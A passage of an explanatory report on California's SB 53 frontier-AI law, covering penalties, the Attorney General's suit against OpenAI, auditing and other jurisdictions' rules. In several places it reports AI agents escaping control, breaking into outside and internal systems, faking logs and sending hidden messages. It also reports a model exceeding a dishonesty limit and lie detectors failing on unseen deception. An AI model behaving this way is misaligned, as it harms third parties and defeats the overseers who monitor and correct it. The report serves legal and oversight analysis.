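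The allegation against xAI is more clear-cut, but it concerns a coding model released in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. xAI allegedly released the model even though it exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. Gallagher rejects the company's excuse that the limit didn't apply to coding, because losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. The same excuse would have been risky after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, unless xAI's framework contained an exception for coding.

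### Proving that a company broke its own rule

A court deciding whether a company broke its framework has to interpret words the company wrote, whereas in an ordinary case about safety rules the words come from a legislature or agency. The company may be the only one that knows what it meant, which raises the question of whether its intention should count.

In contract cases, California courts can resolve a remaining ambiguity against whoever drafted the text. A framework isn't a contract, though, and judges are often reluctant to penalize someone under an unclear rule. OpenAI would surely make that point, but it is less persuasive than usual because the company could have written a clearer rule, or changed the rule by publishing a new version with a reason. The best test would be what an informed reader would have understood on the day of the release. The law makes companies publish their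 frameworks so that outsiders can hold them to what they wrote, and outsiders can't do that if a company can later rely on an intention it never published.

Even with the meaning settled, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company's own conditions applied. That is easy if the framework sets a numerical threshold, but OpenAI's relies on a "holistic judgment", which makes it hard. The Attorney General might have to show that OpenAI never really made the judgment, or that no reasonable person could have reached the same one. Expert testimony that the model was probably autonomous might not be enough.

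The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal records. Its framework promises to document reports to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. If those records show that staff treated the misalignment safeguards as mandatory until shortly before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse. If they show that staff had always assumed the autonomy condition applied, OpenAI would have a good defense to any charge of lying, though not necessarily to the charge of breaking its framework.

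Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI is open to this accusation because it made a fairly specific commitment and then admitted how far its monitoring fell short. A company with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have given its critics much less to cite. OpenAI's current legal framework is vaguer on this point. It has no line requiring misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity, so if OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex under it today, the Midas Project's main argument would have no basis in the text.

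## What are the penalties, and who can enforce them?

A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but only if the state's Attorney General sues. The law also gives smaller developers duties but sets no fine for breaking them. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, the claims he announced were under older and much broader laws.

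### Four grounds for a fine

The California Legislature put the penalties in section 22757.15, which is only two sentences long. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish, or send to the state, a compliant document that the law requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

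Because documents must be "compliant", the first ground for penalties covers incomplete documents as well as missing ones. It applies, for example, to a company that leaves the results of its risk assessments out of a transparency report. It also covers the confidential summaries for Cal OES, and probably the justification a company must give when it changes its framework.

A few duties aren't on the list. A large developer must review its framework every year and keep the unredacted text of its published documents for five years. If it does neither, it hasn't obviously failed to publish, send or report anything, so there may be no fine. (It could still be liable for skipping the review if its framework promises one.)

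The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation". The law doesn't define severity, which could mean the harm a violation caused, the danger it created or how deliberate it was. It sets no minimum penalty and doesn't require judges to consider the company's wealth, although California's Unfair Competition Law does. The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so if a company refuses to publish its framework, the Attorney General needs another law to get a court order compelling it to publish.

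*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), a client briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, gives the correct maximum fine. Some articles give it as $10 million, a figure from an earlier draft of the bill.

### What backs the duties of smaller developers?

The penalties in Section 22757.15 apply only to a "large frontier developer", so Birch, the imaginary start-up with no revenue, wouldn't face a fine under SB 53 even if it ignored all of its duties under the law. Legislators may have wanted to spare start-ups, or they may have missed the gap while amending the bill in its last weeks.

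The Unfair Competition Law is the most likely fallback. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and under the "unlawful" part, a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. California's Supreme Court has allowed this even when the other law gives private people no right to sue. The Attorney General could therefore argue that releasing a frontier model without a transparency report is an unlawful business practice, and ask a judge to order Birch to publish one. He could also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

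Birch would reply that the Legislature chose to penalize only large developers, and that the Attorney General can't use a general law to get around that choice. This argument has some force but probably fails, because California courts usually ask whether another law actually permits the conduct or bars the lawsuit, and SB 53 does neither. It plainly requires Birch to publish the report, and the section reserves for the Attorney General only "a civil penalty described in this section", which doesn't cover penalties under other laws.

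The Unfair Competition Law also lets more people sue. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can bring cases and collect penalties. Private individuals can ask for court orders and the return of their money, but only if they have lost money or property. It's hard to see how a missing transparency report would cost anyone money, so in practice Birch mostly has to worry about public prosecutors.

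### How many violations?

The law sets the maximum "per violation" without defining a violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary large developer from earlier sections, does three things wrong:

- It publishes a transparency report 30 days late.
- Its chief executive makes one false statement to a reporter about the model's safeguards.
- It sells the model for 180 days with filters that block 93% of dangerous requests, when its framework requires 95%.

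The table shows the maximum fine under three ways of counting. It compares each total with one year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and for one with $50 billion. The leading AI companies now have revenue in the tens of billions.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for each broken duty | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
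| One for each month of the framework breach | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 | $8 million | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| One for each day of the late report and the framework breach | 30 + 1 + 180 = 211 | $211 million | 42% | 0.42% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour. For that company, $211 million in penalties would equal about a day and a half of revenue, but the same amount could ruin a company near the revenue threshold.

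The first count is the most natural, because legislatures that want daily fines usually write that each day is a separate violation, and California's didn't. The Attorney General would do better to look for separate broken promises. If Alder's framework also required its release committee to refuse a model with weak filters, and the committee approved this one, that might be a second breach of the framework. False statements are easier to count as separate violations, because the section penalizes a company that "makes a statement". If the chief executive repeated the claim in five interviews, there would arguably be five violations.

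These totals are maximums, and a judge might well fine Alder far less for a complete report that came out a month late. The incentive to comply is therefore weak. If Alder would lose $20 million in sales by waiting two weeks to fix its filters, releasing the model now and paying the full $1 million would be cheaper.

The Unfair Competition Law can produce much larger totals, even though its maximum is $2,500 per violation, because courts have sometimes counted each misleading brochure or each person who received a false claim as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a similar one on false advertising. That came to $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

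### The Attorney General's AI program

Only California's Attorney General can collect SB 53's fines, so enforcing them depends on the priorities and expertise of one elected official's office. Having a single enforcer protects companies from private lawsuits seeking the fines over every small omission in a system card, and from conflicting readings of an unclear law. But if the Attorney General is busy, short of experts or friendly to the industry, a company can break SB 53 without paying the fine.

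Bonta has been trying to build AI expertise in his office. Cease and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", and they expected more enforcement of the state's new AI laws. In February 2026 he told Reuters about an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). SB 69 would have required the office to run a similar program and report on it publicly every year, but a legislative committee held the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, 2025). Without a law like that, the office doesn't have to disclose how many of its staff work on AI or what they have done.

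xAI was one of the program's early targets, but not under SB 53. In January 2026 Bonta's office sent the company a cease-and-desist letter because its chatbot Grok was producing sexually explicit images of people without their consent. This harm is serious but falls far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI said it had added restrictions. Bonta told Reuters that stopping doesn't mean "you get a pass on what you did". If he takes the same view of SB 53, a company that publishes a missing document after a complaint could still be fined for the delay.

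The Attorney General has extra leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over Google, Meta or xAI, because he supervises charities in California and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. He obtained concessions from the company when it restructured in October 2025. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists several, including that safety "will be prioritized" and that OpenAI will stay in California.

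### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

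California Attorney General Bonta's central claim is that the breach was predictable. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it what had happened.

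Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by claiming that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing after evidence showed its safeguards were too weak.

The complaint also describes other incidents, including one in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the others, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The state seems to have learned the higher number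 through its investigation.

In that investigation, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. These allegations are so far unproven, and a company can have legitimate reasons to redact details of security flaws. But if OpenAI can withhold this much from a subpoena, the Attorney General would also struggle to prove that a company had broken its framework, since the best evidence would be in its internal records.

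OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

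The first part of this reply is partly right, since Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, and it could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard of care. But it doesn't answer the accusation of deception, because a company can mislead people about a problem its competitors also have. The new safeguards matter more for the remedy, because a judge may see less need to order changes OpenAI has already made.

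### What could a court order?

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. Xinhua also lists restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title mentions only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

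The size of the penalties again depends on the count. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted every customer who had read a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be:

1,000,000 × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $5 billion

The million is an invented figure, and a judge is unlikely to award anything close to the second total. The court orders probably matter more to OpenAI, because they could control how it tests its most capable models.

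Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Nuisance cases traditionally concern problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, but California courts have applied the idea more broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and individuals shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could answer that the agents attacked particular computer systems, whose owners can sue for themselves, and that a risk to power grids or hospitals is too speculative to count as interference. The number of incidents helps the state because it makes the danger look continuing. Still, this seems like the more uncertain of his two claims.

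### Does the case rely on SB 53?

Bonta doesn't seem to be seeking SB 53's own fines. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Neither the introduction nor the accounts by Boone, Xinhua, Barmann and Johnson mention SB 53, and the penalties Xinhua lists are $2,500 each, not $1 million.

He could still be using SB 53 indirectly. A claim under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of SB 53 without naming SB 53 in the caption, and the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would fit such a claim. Neither the caption nor the coverage shows whether he has made one.

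One comparison suggests that Attorney General Rob Bonta may not have brought a claim under SB 53. When he sued the genetic-testing company 23andMe over a data breach, he alleged violations of two specific privacy laws alongside the Unfair Competition Law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions' DNA Data*. A first case under SB 53 would have been news, so he would have had good reason to announce it. But this is a single example from a different area of law.

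There are good reasons to avoid SB 53 in this case:

- Cal OES had already said that OpenAI didn't have to report the breach, and OpenAI would surely quote that in its defense.
- SB 53 enforces only a company's published framework, not its internal policies. OpenAI's framework at the time of the breach was vague about internal use.
- Its ban on false statements is limited to certain subjects and has a good-faith exception. Under the "fraudulent" part of the Unfair Competition Law, the state mainly has to show that the public was likely to be deceived.
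- The state would have to prove that the models were above the compute threshold.
- SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for the court orders that Bonta wants most.

He hasn't given his reasons publicly, so these are inferences. They suggest that SB 53 is poorly suited to a case about an accident during testing, even a spectacular one, and would be better suited to a case about a missing report or a clear breach of a numerical promise.

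### Lawsuits by nonprofits

Others have sued without waiting for the Attorney General. In September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorized computer access, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

On 12 November, four days before Bonta's case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious one in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

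Nonprofits can't collect civil penalties under either SB 53 or the Unfair Competition Law. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, they also have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organization can count money it spent responding to a business practice that threatened its mission, as long as it didn't spend the money on the lawsuit.

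The nonprofits' harder problem is that they are asking a court to halt an entire industry's research. The companies will probably argue that the Legislature considered the dangers of frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure, so a judge shouldn't use a general law to impose a ban. The nonprofits can reply that SB 53 doesn't declare it lawful to develop a dangerous model. They may be right, but a court would still be reluctant to order a halt on such a broad legal basis.

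### No fines so far

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under section 22757.15 by early December 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a lawsuit seeking one. The lack of news is fairly good evidence that no penalty has been imposed, because the Attorney General can collect one only through a lawsuit, which would normally be public. He might have undisclosed investigations under way, possibly including one into the GPT-5.3-Codex release.

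## Can anyone outside the company check what it publishes?

Outsiders can check some of what a company publishes. Anyone can see whether it has published a framework, compare the framework with an older copy and test a released model. But most promises in a framework concern what happens inside the company, and SB 53 gives outsiders no right to inspect that. A large developer must disclose whether and how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any.

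SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, and legislators removed a later, weaker audit rule from SB 53 before passing the bill. In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Two months later, the state published recommendations that would require developers to do so.

### What would an auditor need?

To check whether Alder, the imaginary large developer from earlier sections, followed its framework, an auditor would need different evidence for different promises in it.

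| Alder's promise | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Filters block at least 95% of dangerous requests before release | The model with the filters it had on release day, and enough computing power to send it many requests |
| The release committee turns down a model whose filters fail | Minutes, messages and interviews with the committee's members |
| Only a few named employees use the unfiltered model | Access logs, and some assurance that they are complete |
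| Alder assesses a model before more than 200 employees use it | Usage records and the dated assessment |

To check the first promise, she has to send enough requests. If she sends 100 and the filters block 93, the true block rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%, so she can't tell whether Alder kept its promise. If they block 930 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 91% to 94%, and she can tell that Alder broke it. She also has to keep her requests secret until the test, or Alder could tune its filters to them.

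She can check the other three promises without using the model, but she needs to see Alder's records and talk to its staff. Similarly, the best evidence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is in OpenAI's internal records.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what helps with the part of the job that does involve the model. They simulated auditors with "probes", small neural networks trained to carry out an audit task on another model. They varied how much of the model a probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, with size standing in for the auditor's computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's final answer alone. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added hidden layers, the intermediate calculations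 between input and output.

The probes had three tasks. The first was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The second was to detect a developer cheating the audit by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The third was to detect whether a language model was lying.

On the last two tasks, the researchers scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

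| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating the gap between groups | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Catching swapped answers | Score rises by about 0.19 in all, from 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further one adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

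An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries. For lie detection, probes that used 3,000 transcripts and none of the model's hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, almost as high as the 0.92 for probes that used 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes that used 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. If a company refuses to give access to its model's internals, a regulator could ask for many more queries instead. This wouldn't work for detecting swapped answers, where probes that used only the final answer never did better than guessing, however many queries they had.

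Access doesn't guarantee a good audit, either. When Goyal and colleagues tested their best-equipped lie detectors on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model changes its answer because the user seems to have harmful intent, the probes did about as well as guessing for two of the language models. Training on more transcripts usually made this slightly worse. This is a problem for auditors because a model that deceives its developer may well do it in a way nobody trained a detector to catch.

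The study is only a rough guide to auditing frontier models. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built for the purpose, and the third used four open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone could verify compliance with a framework. They suggest extending their method to internal documents and logs, which are most of what Alder's auditor needs.

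### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the best real example of the access auditors get when it depends on a company's goodwill. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions, agreed with OpenAI in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

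Even so, they found the agents' secret messages and faked logs, so a few days with the records can be very useful. But OpenAI could have refused to let them in.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI tokens in the inquiry, and that OpenAI paid for them. This meant that the company under investigation controlled the access, the scope and much of the budget, though the payment itself was not sinister, since few nonprofits could afford such a bill.

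### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

On 21 August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, its global affairs team called for a stronger SB 53 in a LinkedIn post. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes two requests:

- Developers should have to monitor new models during development, including in training and evaluation, for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information.
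- Developers should have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

Both requests address what went wrong in July. Neither would necessarily involve an outside auditor, because a company could do its own monitoring.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, it warned about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, now makes much the same argument against OpenAI's proposal. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and review committees could create a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway.

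OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it may want its competitors to face the same burden. That motive would be self-interested, but it wouldn't be a reason to reject good rules. The strength of Kimura's objection depends mostly on who would have to follow the rules. Most start-ups would be exempt if the Legislature put the new duties only on large frontier developers, but the objection would be much stronger if the duties applied to every frontier developer.

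### Two laws about auditors

OpenAI also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on auditing that Newsom signed on 9 September, according to MLex (2026). Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California could "help establish the rules of the road" until then.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system of state-recognized auditors called independent verification organizations (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognizing these organizations by 1 January 2028. It must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.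 Each organization must report yearly on its methods and on changes to its funding, starting no sooner than a year after the state recognizes it.

Under SB 813, a company may pay its own auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule doesn't stop the company from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year.

SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, although a CBS News headline described the new laws as "requiring independent audits". It also doesn't give the recognized organizations a right to enter a lab, query a model or read a company's records, so they will have to negotiate access, as METR did.

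A company's main legal incentive to volunteer for an audit is that, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if a recognized body had certified its model, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. Dropping this made audits less attractive to companies, but it was probably wise, because that much protection from lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

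AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it creates a compulsory register, starting in 2029, for anyone who conducts AI audits, and sets standards for their independence and reporting. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to have an audit either. Someone who checks whether Alder follows its framework would probably have to register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law", and AB 1405 presumably uses a similar definition.

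### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought the deadline for SB 813's criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and required the Government Operations Agency to finish its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. Both dates fall after Newsom leaves office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, could change them.

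Newsom also asked the agency to study whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

- stationing independent verification organizations inside the labs of all large frontier developers, to conduct periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organization regularly confirming that it works;
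- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of losses of control, such as the recent ones.

Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

The agency's recommendations were due on 16 November, and the governor published them on 18 November. They endorse compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further proposals. The state would license auditors, could revoke the licenses of those who lost their independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and officials could order an emergency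 shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model.

These are only proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Becerra has promised to work with them quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". But Moses points out that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. Without such a vote, an audit requirement passed in 2027 would start in January 2028, only months after the state had decided how to recognize auditors.

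### Should audits be mandatory?

Developers currently choose who checks their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is a slight overstatement, because government institutes also test some models, though usually with the developer's consent. In any voluntary system, a company that expects to fail can decline to be tested. Compulsory audits would also benefit a careful company, because customers and regulators would have a better reason to believe its claims than its own word.

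**Cost** is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. METR's $400,000 in tokens is 0.2% of a $200 million training run. The bill would be higher with staff included, and much higher for auditors who stay all year. Suppose a permanent team costs $5 million:

$5 million / $50 billion = 0.01% of revenue

$5 million / $500 million = 1% of revenue

A company just above the revenue threshold would notice the second figure but could still afford it. Delay may be a bigger burden than fees. SecureBio took 18 days from getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to deliver its final report, and a lab racing a competitor will resent the wait. Auditors who already work inside a lab could start earlier, which is an argument for the on-site option in Newsom's order.

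**Secrecy** is a more serious concern. An auditor with a model's weights could leak them, and thieves might find them easier to steal from the auditor than from the company. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access lets people copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. The obvious precaution is to have auditors work on the company's premises and computers, as the investigators at OpenAI did. Auditors may also need less access than companies fear, since one hidden layer gave the lie detectors most of the benefit. For one of the four models, though, deeper layers kept helping, so a rule based on one model could be wrong for another. An audit can still be useful if the company keeps some details secret, as long as it can't delete the auditor's conclusion.

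There may also be **too few qualified auditors**. BSA, a software trade group, told legislators that verification is only as credible as the organizations that do it, and that the state should decide where it needs verification before building a system to regulate the verifiers. The pool of experts is small, and AI companies recruit from it. Two contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues have since joined such companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. But if the state waits for more auditors before requiring audits, it could wait indefinitely, because few firms will train people for work that nobody has to buy. The state could start with the promises that ordinary auditors can check from minutes, logs and interviews, and add the harder technical tests as more experts become available.

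Qualified auditors still have to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the best-known evaluators, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, so that the labs keep working with them. Banning payment that depends on an audit's result does little to reduce this pressure. Having the state assign auditors would help more, because an auditor wouldn't risk losing its next contract by giving an unfavorable report.

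Mandatory audits would also do little good if the frameworks stayed vague. A clean audit might even reassure the public about a framework in which the company committed to almost nothing, so an audit requirement needs to include minimum standards for the frameworks.

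## How does SB 53 fit with federal, other state and European rules?

New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy most of SB 53 but are stricter in parts, and both apply from 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates many of the same models but relies more on confidential reports to a regulator. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so SB 53 remains in force despite a year of federal efforts to get rid of state AI laws.

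### The four sets of rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. That version closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but differs in a few important ways. Illinois followed on 6 July with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

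The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with it. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

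The table's New York and Illinois entries come from the texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market; no revenue test |
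| Framework | Public; describes how the company "approaches" ten matters | Public; describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Public; same wording as California | Full version to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Model report | Public, by deployment | Same | Same, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format | Full version to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary only where necessary |
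| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has happened | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Audits | None | None | Yearly independent audit | No compliance audit, but outside evaluators must normally test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
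| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

All three states also give companies only 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that puts lives in imminent danger.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. Both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Since all three states define a large frontier developer in nearly the same words, these lists should also show which companies consider themselves covered in California.

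New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, such as one specifying what "in detail" means. No California agency has the power to write rules for frameworks.

### Where one document is enough

A large developer can probably use one framework for all three states, because the ten matters it must cover are the same. It would have to write the framework to New York's standard, which restores some detail that California's legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025. A company could publish a vaguer framework for California alone, but it would have to explain why its New York framework was more detailed.

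A single framework also exposes the company to three sets of fines. Suppose that in 2028 Alder, the imaginary large developer from earlier sections, releases a model with filters that block 93% of dangerous requests when its framework requires 95%. If each state counts this as one violation, the maximum for a first offense is:

$1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million

If Alder does it again with its next model, the maximum is:

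$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

The Illinois audit matters more than the fines, which are still small for the largest companies. Alder's auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether Alder has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its framework. Neither Alder nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and Alder can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If Alder uses the same framework in every state, the Illinois auditor will check the same promises that bind it in California, and California's Attorney General can read the result. The Illinois audit may therefore provide much of the verification that California's law lacks, though not before 2028. It doesn't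 cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the Illinois law.

One system card can likewise serve as the transparency report in all three states. The only extra requirement is Illinois's machine-readable format, which the state's law doesn't define. A data file published with the card would probably meet it.

Developers must report incidents to each state separately, so in practice they will have to work to the shortest deadline. If Alder learns enough at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened, it must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its California deadline would be 16 March. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which Cal OES said OpenAI didn't have to report, might not count in New York or Illinois either, unless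 officials there interpret the definition differently.

Alder could also send all three states the same summary of its internal-use assessments, but New York and Illinois, unlike Cal OES, must agree to any change in the three-month schedule. New York's office may also pass the summaries on to other government bodies. SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES do that, so California's Attorney General might get a summary from New York that Cal OES isn't clearly allowed to share.

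### Public in California, confidential in Brussels

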